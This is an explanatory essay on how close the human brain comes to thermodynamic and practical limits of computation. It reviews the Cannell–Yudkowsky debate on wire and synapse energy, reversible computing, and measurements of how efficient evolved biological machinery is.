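Estimates for chips vary similarly, even though engineers know exactly how chips work. DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, in *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*, put computers at 100 to 10,000 times the limit. In IEEE Spectrum's *Zeptojoule nanomagnetic switch supports fundamental limit of computing*, Jeffrey Bokor, one of the switch's developers, suggests a factor of about a million. Takahashi gives 10⁻¹⁷ joules as the switching energy of a modern computer, about 3,500 times the limit, while the figures from Davidson and colleagues come to three million times the limit for each FLOP. Switching a transistor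 takes much less energy than an arithmetic operation, which involves many transistors and the wires between them. Comparing the brain's energy per synaptic event with a chip's energy per transistor switch therefore makes the brain look worse than it is.

Another comparison, which doesn't depend on the Landauer limit, is between biological and artificial synapses. IEEE Spectrum's *Superconducting synapse could let neuromorphic chips beat brain's energy efficiency* describes a device from NIST, the US standards institute, that can run at 100 billion cycles a second and uses less than one attojoule per spike. Human neurons use more than 1,000 times as much. But superconductors need extreme cold. Cooling the device to 4 kelvin with a perfect refrigerator would bring the total to about 70 attojoules per spike, and a refrigerator that needed ten times as much work would eliminate most of the advantage.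 These figures also cover only the synapse, not the wiring that a whole artificial brain would need. Physics clearly permits components much faster than a synapse, but it is still unknown whether a complete machine made of them would use less energy than a brain.

### The limit as a ceiling on the brain's computation

In a 2020 report, Joseph Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, asked how much computing power would be enough to match the brain at its tasks. He used the Landauer limit in a way that avoids settling what counts as an operation. The limit implies that the brain can erase at most about 10²² bits per second. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP to reproduce whatever the brain does for each bit it erases, then 10²² FLOP per second is enough.

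The step from erasures to FLOP is the most open to challenge, because a brain that computed reversibly could do elaborate work while erasing very little. Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, thought it very unlikely that the brain does this. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), he gives the example of a rock flying towards someone's head. Trillions of photons bounce off the rock towards the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a choice between dodging left and dodging right, so it throws away almost all of the information.

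Jared Kaplan, then a professor of physics at Johns Hopkins University, gave further reasons in Open Philanthropy's notes on *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020). Neurons release heat by making their signals large enough to stand out from noise. They also depend on diffusion, the spreading of molecules, which always increases entropy. To compute reversibly, each neuron would need very specialised parts in a carefully controlled environment, and Kaplan doubted that such a delicate system could keep working for long.

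Both physicists accepted the ceiling but expected the true figure to be much lower. Kaplan compared the method to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. He thought most of the brain's computation is visible in the signals between neurons, so a brain near the Landauer limit would have to do a huge amount of hidden computing inside each cell. He found this implausible because neurons are so similar across species, and a simple animal with only a few of them shows no sign of so much computing power.

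Riedel argued that the brain is far from physical limits because most of what happens in it, such as maintaining its cells, releases heat without computing anything. He also mentioned biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate roughly five bits.

These judgements are good evidence for claim A, although both men gave them informally and neither quantified the gap. They are much weaker evidence for claim B. Riedel described getting a useful, large-scale computer close to the Landauer limit as an extraordinarily hard engineering problem. Human engineers have not solved it, and he thought it reasonable to guess that evolution has not either. If the problem is that hard, the brain could be quite close to the practical limit even though it is far from the fundamental one.

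Kaplan valued the ceiling mainly as an answer to people who believe that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes, or that matching it would take a detailed simulation of its chemistry. A one-gigawatt data centre of current chips also performs about 10²² FLOP per second. If Carlsmith's reasoning is right, one such site has at least the raw computing power needed to match one brain, and probably far more, though it would still need suitable software and enough fast memory.

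### A brain a million times faster

For a mind running at a million times human speed, a second would last eleven and a half days and a week about 19,000 years. Yudkowsky's claim that physics allows such a mind at the size of a brain depends on the energy figure in the same chapter. Running all the brain's operations a million times faster, at the same energy per operation, would raise its power from 10 watts to 10 megawatts. But if the brain uses five million times the minimum energy, an ideal machine could do the same work on 2 watts. A real machine would need more, but it could be much less efficient than the ideal without overheating.

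A smaller ratio leaves no such room. By Ma and Guo's count, even a perfect machine would need 2.4 megawatts to run a million times faster than the brain. The speed-up is therefore not separate evidence that the brain is wasteful.

Cannell replies in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is slow in order to save energy. Cannell estimates that a digital circuit running at the same low voltage as the brain's signals could switch about a thousand times faster, so the voltage is not what limits the brain's speed. But if the brain already uses close to the minimum energy its kind of computing requires, a million-fold speed-up would take about 10 megawatts, and a brain-sized machine could not get rid of the heat.

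A sphere with the volume of a brain has a surface area of about 0.055 square metres. To radiate 10 megawatts, it would have to be at about 7,500 kelvin, hotter than the surface of the Sun. Cannell assumes a smaller surface and so gets a higher temperature. Water cooling would not solve the problem. If the water warmed by 50 degrees on the way through, nearly 50 litres would have to flow every second through a machine with a volume of little more than one litre.

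The calculation rules out a brain-sized machine, but Oliver Habryka, commenting on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, asked why a superintelligence would not build a factory-sized brain. At 100 kilowatts per rack, 10 megawatts of hardware would fill 100 racks, which would be routine to cool.

The disadvantage of a bigger machine is longer signal delays. The fastest signals in a brain cover about 10 centimetres in a millisecond, which is also the shortest interval between a neuron's spikes. In the version that runs a million times faster, that interval shrinks to a nanosecond, and a signal moving at half the speed of light covers only 15 centimetres, barely enough to cross a brain. Crossing a 10-metre room would take 67 nanoseconds. A train of thought that needed a signal to cross the room at every step would run about 15,000 times faster than in a brain, instead of a million times faster. In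 a 300-metre data centre, it would run about 500 times faster. Work that used only neighbouring components would lose much less speed, so the overall speed would depend on how often distant parts of the mind had to exchange signals.

A smaller speed-up avoids most of this trouble. At 10,000 times human speed, the figure on the book's companion page, a machine as efficient as a brain would draw 100 kilowatts. Its signals could travel 15 metres in the time allowed for one step, so it could fill a large room without signal delays slowing it down. At a thousandth of the brain's efficiency, it would draw 100 megawatts, as much as a sizeable data centre, and the delays across a building that large would slow it down again.

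A faster mind would still have to wait for the outside world. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagines a fast AI that orders custom-made proteins from laboratories and uses them to build quicker tools. This takes about a week, which the AI would experience as 19,000 years if it were sped up a million-fold. Takahashi argues that experiments would also slow self-improvement. To build better hardware from unfamiliar physical effects, a mind has to test its ideas by experiment, and the experiments can't run faster than the physical processes involved. Simulating them would often be slower, because the simulation has to work at a finer level of detail than the effect under study.

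## The argument that the brain is near a practical optimum

Jacob Cannell, an engineer with a background in graphics hardware and machine learning, accepts most of Yudkowsky's facts about neurons but draws the opposite conclusion. His 2022 essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that an ordinary computer of the brain's size would need nearly as much energy to do the same work. He puts the energy of a reliable bit at tens of times the Landauer limit, and says a wire uses at least that much again for every few nanometres of its length. He treats a synapse as performing a multiplication, which takes about 100,000 charged particles. His total is within about a factor of ten of the 10 watts he allows the brain. He adds that the brain can't save energy by shrinking because it has to stay cool.

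The essay attracted little discussion until April 2023, when Cannell built on it in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* and called Yudkowsky "completely out of his depth" on the subject. Yudkowsky, several physicists and others then argued over the calculation on the forum LessWrong, many of them in reply to Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023).

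### The energy of a reliable bit

A chip keeps a bit in place with an energy barrier between the state that means 0 and the state that means 1. Heat constantly jostles the bit, and the chance that a jolt carries it over a barrier of height E is roughly

e^(−E/kT)

At room temperature kT is 0.026 electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). A barrier at the Landauer limit, 0.018 eV, fails half the time, and a barrier of 0.1 eV still fails about 2% of the time. A graphics chip makes roughly 10¹⁹ switches a second, so it needs a far lower failure rate. Cannell therefore uses 1 eV, 56 times the Landauer limit, as the energy of a reliable bit.

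He calculates that a chip with 1 eV bits would make about two errors a month, but the formula gives around a hundred a second. Two a month would require about 1.5 eV. The correction slightly raises the energy needed for a reliable bit, which helps his case.

DaemonicSigil (2023), a pseudonymous critic, objected in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that a machine needs the high barrier but does not have to waste the energy in it. The critic pointed out that Michael Frank, the reversible-computing researcher whose paper Cannell relied on, goes on to say in that paper that a machine can recover part of that energy when it erases the bit.

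DaemonicSigil then tested the idea in a simulation described in *time and energy costs to erase a bit*. A particle hops between four states in a row. The outer two represent 0 and 1, and the inner two start at a high energy and form the barrier. To erase the bit, the controller lowers the inner states and raises the outer ones, so the particle moves to the middle, where it can wander freely. Then the controller pushes it gently to one side. Erasing the bit this way used 0.81 kT on average, close to the Landauer limit of 0.69 kT, and failed once in 10¹⁵ tries. Landauer's method, which leaves the barrier in place and lifts the particle over it, used about 20 kT in the same simulation. The lower-energy method took about 1,200 times as long as a typical hop, but a computer could make up for that by running many erasers in parallel.

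Cannell replied that using little energy on average over many trials is not the same as erasing a particular bit reliably. He also argued that moving the barrier means moving other particles, each of which needs its own reliable bit that takes a lot of energy. DaemonicSigil answered that only the energy was an average, and that each erasure was almost certain to succeed. The barrier also moves the same way every time, so moving it creates no new information to erase. DaemonicSigil's argument is stronger. Experimenters testing the Landauer limit in the laboratory also lowered the barrier before pushing the particle across, and their results for very slow erasures came within a few hundredths of kT of the limit.

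Cannell had quoted Frank's statement that any reliable, irreversible device must dissipate about 1 eV per operation, "full stop, end of story". Frank later explained that he had meant conventional designs, which erase a bit by throwing away the whole signal. More complicated procedures can dissipate less in theory, he wrote, but they generally take longer, and most studies of them leave out the energy needed to run the controls. So about 1 eV is a practical limit for machines that discard their signals, as today's chips do.

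### Wires as chains of bits

Cannell applies the same reasoning to interconnect. He models a wire as a row of tiny computers, or "tiles", that each copy a bit from a neighbour and erase the bit they held before. A tile is as wide as the quantum wavelength of an electron, about a nanometre at 1 eV. At one reliable bit per tile, he estimates that a wire uses about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). With a tenth of the voltage and complex error correction, this falls to about 10 femtojoules. Measured values for chip wires range from tens of femtojoules to a hundred, and Cannell regards the match as strong support for his model.

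For the brain, he assumes about a billion metres of nerve fibre that carries 10 bits a second on average. This gives a minimum of about 1 watt for reliable signals, or 0.1 watts if the brain can work with less reliable ones. He also cites Ralph Merkle's estimate that a spike uses about 5 femtojoules per millimetre of fibre, which is less than the 10 femtojoules he gives as the bottom of the range.

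The length of the wires matters as much as the energy per millimetre. A graphics chip keeps its data in separate memory about 3 centimetres away. By Cannell's figures, reading a brain's worth of synaptic weights (10¹⁵ bits) across that distance would take 3 kilojoules, and doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A brain stores each weight in the synapse that uses it, so only the neurons' signals have to travel far, and there are about 10,000 times fewer signals than weights. This advantage comes from the brain's layout and does not depend on the tile model being right, because real chip wires use about as much energy as Cannell says.

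In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), the physicist Steven Byrnes rejects treating a wire as a row of tiles that copy bits to one another. He considers a chip wire 100 micrometres long. A signal crosses it in about a picosecond, but the transistor at one end takes perhaps a hundred times as long to change the voltage, so the voltage rises or falls along the whole wire together. Landauer's argument applies when a copying step merges the four possible states of two bits (00, 01, 10 and 11) into two (00 and 11). It doesn't apply to this wire, because neighbouring stretches never hold different bits and so there are no states to merge.

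In Byrnes's account, a wire uses energy because it forms a capacitor with the metal around it. Changing the wire's voltage charges or discharges that capacitor, which loses energy in proportion to the square of the voltage. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal in a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the electrical noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both transistors and wires because it is simpler. Running the wires at 0.7 millivolts would cut their losses by a factor of about 500,000.

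This also explains why Cannell's figure fits real chips. Byrnes's formula gives about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre at 500 millivolts, which is in the same range as the tile model's figure, so the fit with real chips is not evidence for the tile model.

Cannell replied that a wire that did not erase errors at every step would accumulate noise until the bit was lost. Byrnes answered that engineers have long studied noise in wires, and that he would remain sceptical unless Cannell could derive the effect from the standard formulas. Cannell also predicted that any low-voltage scheme would either fail or turn out to be reversible in some way.

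Nobody has made such a scheme work in a commercial chip. One approach would put a tiny voltage converter next to every transistor, and another would replace transistors with mechanical switches that carry many electrons' worth of charge. A group at IBM worked on converters made from piezoelectric blocks, which change shape under a voltage, but seems to have abandoned them. Byrnes thinks several of these ideas are sound physics but is "not particularly holding [his] breath" for any of them. If he is right, Cannell mistook a convention of chip design for a physical limit, though the convention may be very hard to change.

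### A cable that beats the bound

Ege Erdil, another participant, distrusted the tile model but thought its agreement with real wires was too good to be a coincidence. He suggested looking for an actual cable that used less energy than the bound allowed. Cannell said he would change his mind at once if someone found a conventional room-temperature wire that measurably used less than about 2 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

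In the prize thread, spxtr, a pseudonymous physicist who works in nanoelectronics, discussed the idea using the example of a rigid coaxial cable, the LDF5-50A. According to the cable's specifications, a 5 gigahertz signal weakens by 10.9 decibels over 100 metres, so if 1 watt goes in, about 0.08 watts come out and 0.92 watts heat the cable.

The number of bits the cable can carry depends on how far the arriving signal stands above the noise. At 370 kelvin, near the top of the cable's rated range, the thermal noise across 5 gigahertz is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ watts. Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, with bandwidth B, signal power S and noise power N, then gives

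B × log₂(1 + S/N) = 5 × 10⁹ × log₂(3.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits per second

A hundred metres is 10⁵ millimetres, so the heat per bit per millimetre is

0.92 ÷ (1.6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules

That is 0.06 femtojoules, less than 1/150 of the 10-femtojoule minimum in Cannell's essay and about 1/35 of the figure he said would change his mind.

Shannon's formula assumes perfect coding, which real equipment never achieves, but the result does not depend on that assumption. If the input is only a milliwatt and each cycle carries a single bit, the cable loses about 0.002 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and the signal still arrives three million times stronger than the noise.

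Cannell replied that real cable systems use 1 to 5 femtojoules, but spxtr pointed out that those figures include the powered electronics at each end. Measurements of a similar kind of link support this explanation. Signal Integrity Journal's *How Interconnects Work* reports that sending a bit across a circuit board takes about 5,000 femtojoules, and that circuits on the chips at either end dissipate about 90% of it.

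His other reply was that a coaxial cable is the wrong comparison because it is thousands of times thicker than a chip wire. It also carries pulses that charge only the stretch they are passing through, while a chip wire has to charge along its whole length each time the bit changes. The two do behave differently. According to SigCon's *Chip-Scale Transmission Lines*, chip wires are so thin that resistance mostly determines their behavior, while it matters far less in the much thicker tracks of a circuit board. DaemonicSigil also agreed that Cannell's model gives good numbers for wires inside chips.

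But Cannell predicted that no irreversible signal passed along by electrons in an ordinary metal could use less than 2 femtojoules, and the cable's signal does. He could call that signal reversible, as he does with light in an optical fibre, but then his bound no longer covers every ordinary metal wire. The limit could still be close to what he says for wires thin enough to pack into a chip or a skull, but it would depend on the properties of those wires and the switches attached to them, and his argument from erasure does not establish it.

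### The synapse as a multiplier

In an artificial neural network, each connection multiplies the incoming signal by a stored number, its weight. Cannell thinks a synapse does the same job with chemicals and electric current. He answers Yudkowsky's complaint about wasted ions by pointing out that an analog device needs a lot of particles to be precise.

If N particles each have some chance of crossing a membrane, the number that cross will vary by roughly the square root of N. To tell 256 levels apart (8 bits of precision), the square root of N has to be about 256, so N has to be about 65,000. Cannell's fuller calculation gives about 100,000. At 0.06 eV per particle, one multiplication takes 6,000 eV, or about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. He notes that neuroscientists estimate that a similar number of ions cross the membrane at a typical synapse.

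The result is sensitive to precision, because each extra bit needs four times as many particles. Cannell chose 8 bits partly because artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well. The measurements he cites from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, suggest an average of about 5 bits, which would need about 1,000 particles. Using 8 bits instead of 5 raises the minimum energy by a factor of 64. Cannell defends the higher figure by arguing that synapses vary a great deal and that the most precise ones account for most of the energy.

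In the prize thread, Yudkowsky asked how a brain could be anywhere near the limit when each spike releases about 10,000 molecules at a synapse and lets thousands of ions through membranes, all of which cells must pump back. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores its weight, adjusts it during learning and amplifies the signal, and that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do the same. Yudkowsky said the claim "fails a basic sanity check".

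Cannell explains what the particles could be for, but he does not show that thinking requires so much precision, and his explanation covers only synapses. The nerves that carry the signal to kick a leg do no multiplication along their length. Riedel gave this example in his interview with Open Philanthropy and said such nerves use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires for so simple a message.

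DaemonicSigil argued that nothing in physics requires a machine to multiply with analog signals, and that a digital multiplication could in principle erase only its two 8-bit inputs. Erasing those 16 bits at about 0.02 eV each would take 0.32 eV, about 19,000 times less than Cannell's figure for a multiplication. Cannell called this nonsense, saying it ignores the energy needed for reliable bits, the design of real multipliers and the wires between their parts.

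Both figures can be right because they describe different machines. A standard 8-bit digital multiplier has roughly 300 logic gates, and in an ordinary chip each gate discards information. Only a reversible multiplier could avoid erasing anything until the end. The table shows how the energy grows as the assumptions become more conventional. It uses Cannell's allowance of 10 eV for each device and its wiring.

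| What does the work | Assumption | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible multiplier | Erases 16 bits at 0.02 eV | 0.32 eV |
| Ordinary multiplier at the Landauer limit | 300 gates at 0.018 eV | 5 eV |
| Ordinary multiplier with reliable bits | 300 gates at 1 eV | 300 eV |
| The same, with wiring | 300 gates at 10 eV | 3,000 eV |
| Analog multiplier | 100,000 particles at 0.06 eV | 6,000 eV |
| Circuit that does everything Cannell thinks a synapse does | 10,000 to 100,000 transistors at 10 eV | 100,000 to 1,000,000 eV |
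| One synaptic event in the brain | 10 watts shared among 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ events a second | 60,000 to 600,000 eV |

The brain looks close to optimal compared with a circuit that does everything on Cannell's list. It uses 10 to 100 times as much energy as a bare analog multiplication, and at least hundreds of thousands of times as much as a reversible one.

A commenter in the thread also questioned the comparison, because simulating a system can take more operations than the system usefully performs. Simulating every particle in a box of gas might take 10¹⁵ operations a second, but the gas is not performing 10¹⁵ useful operations. Similarly, imitating a synapse may take a multiplication even if the brain doesn't need that multiplication to think. Engineers can often remove many of the connections in an artificial neural network without much effect on what it does, and the same could be true of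 a brain.

Cannell replied that this is a question about software. A student's first program may waste most of a graphics chip's capacity, but that doesn't change the chip's speed. This is a fair defence of a claim about hardware, but it doesn't show how much of the brain's work a better learning algorithm could avoid.

Cannell estimates that the brain's wires need at least 0.1 to 1 watt and its synapses about the same, for a total minimum of 0.2 to 2 watts. The brain uses 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times that minimum. He describes the brain as "at or within an OOM [order of magnitude] or so" of the limit for its size.

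### Size and cooling

The condition "for its size" matters because a smaller brain would have shorter wires. Based on the space that synapses and fibres need, Cannell estimates that the brain's radius is at most 100 times larger than necessary, and more likely about 10 times. He argues that heat prevents it from shrinking. A body that can lose heat only by radiation gets hotter as its surface gets smaller, and he calculates that a brain with a tenth of its present radius and the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin.

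Cannell's argument starts from too high a temperature. He gives the brain a surface of only 0.01 square metres and concludes that an uncooled brain would boil its own blood. A brain-sized sphere has more than five times that surface, and 10 watts would keep it at about −35 °C in empty space.

A commenter named John pointed out that radiation is also the wrong mechanism, because blood cools a brain and a heatsink cools a chip by direct contact. Shorter wires would also produce less heat. In John's rough calculation these effects cancelled out, so a smaller brain would be no hotter, though he was unsure how steeply the temperature could fall between the brain's interior and its coolant. He added that the brain is at most about 2.5 degrees warmer than the blood, and that liquid nitrogen would allow a difference about a hundred times as large.

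Cannell partly conceded, saying that he had meant the radiation temperature only as a starting point, for a brain with no other cooling, and that the section was not central to his argument. But he pointed out that John's calculation left out the synapses. Shrinking a brain shortens its wires but doesn't reduce the energy its synapses use. If the radius were a tenth as large, each square centimetre of surface would have to carry away ten times as much heat from the wires and a hundred times as much from the synapses.

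Engineers could manage even a hundredfold increase. A large graphics chip gives off about 300 watts through roughly 6 square centimetres, thousands of times as much heat per unit of area as a brain, though its flat shape makes it easier to cool than a solid object that produces heat throughout. Cannell agreed that the brain is nowhere near the technological limits of cooling, but argued that an animal with little energy to spare could not pump that much coolant. That may explain why brains are the size they are, but a machine with a power supply would not face the same constraint.

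### The prize

Gietelink Oldenziel, who could not judge the physics, had offered the prize for arguments that moved the debate forward, regardless of which side they supported. More than a hundred comments followed. In July 2023 he named four winners in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*: Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Erdil and spxtr. Each received $150, and Cannell contributed part of the money.

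Byrnes won for his patient case against the tile model, DaemonicSigil for the work on erasing a bit, and spxtr for several comments, especially the cable calculation. Erdil won for pressing both sides to state exactly where they disagreed.

The organiser had once given a talk on Cannell's views and had been "very sympathetic" to them, but by the end he was "much more skeptical". He thought the tile model was probably invalid, and that Cannell's claims needed to be stated much more explicitly and peer reviewed. He still found many of the points about design tradeoffs sensible and important. He called himself a layman, so his change of mind is weaker evidence than the calculations that caused it.

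### What holds for conventional machines

Early in the debate, a commenter complained that Cannell kept saying the brain was near the thermodynamic limits of computation when he meant only that it was near the limits for machines that don't use reversible computing. Cannell agreed and said he should at least have written "limits for conventional computation".

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell (2023) restates his position without the stronger claim. He says the brain is reasonably close to the Pareto frontier for practical machines, but agrees that it is orders of magnitude from the limit for reversible ones. If Yudkowsky meant that limit when he gave his figure of six orders of magnitude, Cannell does not dispute it.

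His best argument that no practical machine could be six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than the brain doesn't depend on tiles or cooling. The brain uses up to about 600,000 eV for each synaptic event. A machine that did the same work on a millionth of the energy would have 0.6 eV per event, which is less than a conventional chip needs to handle a single reliable bit. If each event is equivalent to even one 8-bit multiplication, an ordinary digital circuit needs about 300 eV for it, before counting any wires. A conventional machine could then beat the brain by at most about three orders of magnitude, and probably by much less once wires are included. The argument depends on that assumption about multiplications, so it wouldn't apply to a machine that could think just as well with far fewer of them.

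Some of Cannell's other claims hold up better than others. The figure of 1 eV for a reliable bit holds for chips that discard their signals. The brain stores each weight where it is used, which is a real advantage over today's chips. His figures for wires describe current practice well, but they are not a physical limit, even for irreversible machines. Byrnes's low-voltage switches could erase information as today's transistors do and still use far less energy in their wires. "Conventional" therefore has to mean something like "built with ordinary transistor voltages", which restricts future engineers much less than a law of thermodynamics would. The cooling argument explains the size of an animal's brain but does not limit the size of a machine's.

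Cannell also argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that if the brain were six orders of magnitude from the practical limit, chips should have overtaken it easily before manufacturers ran out of ways to shrink transistors. Instead, manufacturers are approaching that point while the brain still has an advantage. This is reasonable evidence about current kinds of chips. It is weaker evidence about machines with a different layout, and Cannell expects engineers to close the remaining gap by building hardware that works more like a brain.

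Reversible computing will largely determine how long the restriction to conventional machines matters. In 2023 Cannell dismissed it as "the field of a single lone researcher and some grad students", meaning Frank. Frank's career partly supports that description. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), he gave up the work when industry showed little interest, and left the field for a while to open an internet café. He later built a research group at Sandia National Laboratories.

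But others were working on reversible computing even then. Vaire already existed, and Hannah Earley, now its technology chief, had published a rigorous analysis in 2022 of how efficient reversible computers could be. She found that they would give off much less heat than conventional ones, but always some. Frank said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) that the main unsolved problem is the tradeoff between speed and energy. He knew of no fundamental limit on how far engineers could improve it, but thought one might exist. In his later comment on DaemonicSigil's simulation, he wrote that reversible computing would not become practical until many more people worked on it seriously.

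## How close evolution comes to the best possible design

Cannell believes natural selection has brought the brain near the best a practical machine can do, while Yudkowsky believes it has left a great deal of waste. Biologists have measured how close many other products of evolution, from single enzymes to whole leaves, come to their limits. Some are almost perfect and others are thousands of times worse than they could be, so it matters which of them the brain resembles.

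### What optimal means for an organism

Natural selection works only on the variants that turn up in a population. It tends towards the best design that small steps can reach, and every step has to leave the animal able to survive and breed.

Ancestry rules out many good designs. In a giraffe, one nerve to the voice box runs from the brain down into the chest, loops around an artery near the heart and climbs back up the neck, a detour of several metres. The same route was short in the giraffe's fish ancestors, and changing it now would mean reworking how the embryo develops. Evolution is also limited to materials that cells can make, so animals have nerves made of salt water, fat and protein rather than copper wire. Improving one feature can also worsen others. A thicker nerve fibre, for example, carries signals faster but takes up more space and uses more energy.

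When biologists call a design optimal, they usually mean that no alternative that evolution could reach would leave more descendants. Such a design could still fall well short of the practical limit for a machine, and even further short of the fundamental limit. A figure such as "1.3 times the minimum" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which minimum it refers to.

### Molecular machines and single photons

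ATP synthase, the enzyme that Yudkowsky accepts may be close to perfect, makes the cell's fuel molecule, ATP. Protons flowing through a membrane turn a ring in the enzyme, and a shaft attached to the ring forces the ingredients of ATP together, making three molecules per turn. Part of the enzyme also runs backwards as a motor that burns ATP. In the late 1990s, researchers in Japan attached a long protein filament to the shaft and watched it sweep through water under a microscope. From the drag on the filament, they worked out a torque of about 40 piconewton-nanometres. One ATP molecule drives a third of a turn, so the work it did was

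40 × 2π/3 ≈ 84 piconewton-nanometres, or 8.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules

An ATP molecule in a cell releases roughly 8 to 10 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Almost all of the energy went into turning the filament, so no redesign could be much more efficient.

Protein synthesis is closer to computation, because it involves putting symbols in a particular order. Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues compared the energy it uses with the Landauer limit in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (2017). A ribosome, the cell's protein-building machine, joins amino acids in the order a gene specifies. Picking the right one from an even mixture of 20 kinds reduces 20 possibilities to one, which takes at least kT ln 20, or 1.24 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The ribosome uses four ATP molecules for each amino acid, or 3.17 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 26 times the minimum. DNA has four letters, so copying one takes at least kT ln 4,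 but cells use 12 ATP molecules, 165 times the minimum.

The true gap for proteins is probably smaller than 26. The minimum leaves out the work of gathering loose amino acids from the surrounding fluid, and one partial correction for this raises the minimum by a factor of 1.6. It also leaves out the energy the ribosome uses to check that it has the right amino acid.

Kempes and colleagues also looked at whole cells. The smallest bacteria use over ten times as much energy per useful amino acid as the largest, because most of the protein they make only replaces damaged protein. Large bacteria, yeast and mammalian cells all come close to the efficiency of the ribosome itself. Evolution seems to have reached this level early and stayed there. But Kempes and colleagues warn that their figures do not prove that selection favoured efficiency, since most chemical processes capable of the job might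 be about as efficient.

The eye reaches a different kind of limit, because a single photon can trigger one of its light-sensitive cells, called rods, and no detector can respond to less light than that. In a 1942 experiment, people in a dark room could see a flash when about 100 photons reached the eye. Rods absorbed at most about ten of these, spread over a patch of some 500 rods. Two photons would rarely have hit the same rod, so one must be enough to trigger it. The eye is much further from the limit as a collector of light, since it loses about nine in ten photons before a rod can use them.

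### The energy in a nerve impulse

A nerve impulse begins when sodium ions rush into a fibre and raise its voltage. Potassium ions then rush out and lower it, and pumps use ATP to put the ions back. The minimum sodium needed for the impulse is the amount that charges the fibre's membrane to the peak voltage. If potassium starts to leave while sodium is still entering, the two currents partly cancel, and the fibre must take in more sodium to reach the same peak.

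Older energy budgets for the brain assumed that a nerve impulse used four times the minimum energy. Alle and colleagues, in *Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers* (2009), found a factor of only 1.3 in thin fibres from the rat hippocampus. The sodium current in these fibres stops quickly and the potassium current starts late, so they hardly overlap. Hu, Roth and colleagues, in *Complementary Tuning of Na+ and K+ Channel Gating* (2018), found a factor of 1.6 in fast-firing nerve cells, although one might expect their brief, frequent impulses to waste more.

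Not every animal does so well. *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* (Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues, 2010) compared computer models of seven kinds of neuron. The sodium figures are in nanocoulombs of charge per square centimetre of membrane.

| Neuron | Sodium used | Minimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squid giant axon, at 6.3 °C | 1,098 | 98 | 11.2 |
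| Crab leg motor neuron | 364 | 106 | 3.4 |
| Honeybee Kenyon cell | 186 | 61 | 3.0 |
| Mouse fast-spiking neuron | 315 | 129 | 2.4 |
| Rat hippocampal interneuron | 76 | 56 | 1.4 |
| Rat granule cell | 72 | 69 | 1.0 |
| Mouse thalamic relay neuron | 65 | 65 | 1.0 |

Sengupta and colleagues then let an optimisation program adjust the number and timing of the ion channels. It cut the squid axon's energy use by a factor of about four but could not improve the mouse relay neuron. Temperature explains part of the squid axon's poor result, since its ratio falls to 3.85 at 18 °C. The squid also uses this axon to escape predators, when a fast signal matters far more than saving energy.

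In all these studies the minimum applies only to one kind of device, a membrane in salt water that has to reach a certain voltage. The brain is much further from the Landauer limit. Karbowski's *Information thermodynamics* (2024) puts the energy needed to send one bit through a chemical synapse at around 10⁵ kT, and for a synapse to learn one bit at around 5 × 10⁶ kT. These are about 140,000 and 7 million times the limit. The lower figure is within a factor of three of the minimum that Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* gives for an analog multiplication. Mammals have nearly perfected the salt-water nerve fibre, but it is part of a system that uses at least 100,000 times the fundamental minimum energy.

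### Communication uses more energy than computation

William Levy and Victoria Calvert, at the University of Virginia, tried to separate the energy the cortex uses for computing from the energy it uses to send the results elsewhere. In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), they put communication at over 20 times computation. In a revised version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, they lowered their estimate for computation to 0.1 watts and put long-distance communication at 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. The computation estimate halved between versions, which suggests how uncertain it is, but communication dominates in both.

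Levy and Calvert assume that evolution has maximised the number of bits a neuron computes per joule, and test this by predicting how many synaptic signals it takes to make a neuron fire. Two predictions, 2,500 and 2,000, were close enough to make the theory plausible. But they calculate that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times more energy than the physical ideal.

If the cortex used no energy for computation, its total power use for computation and communication would fall from 3.6 watts to 3.5, a drop of under 3%. An animal would therefore gain little from a mutation that made its neurons compute more efficiently, however far they were from the ideal. In chips, too, communication can use far more energy than computation. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can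 take some 64,000 times as much.

Much of the brain's structure makes sense as a way to communicate using fewer resources. In *Why a Bigger Brain?*, a chapter of *Principles of Neural Design*, the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin derive three rules: send only what is needed, send it at the lowest acceptable rate, and keep the wires as short and thin as possible.

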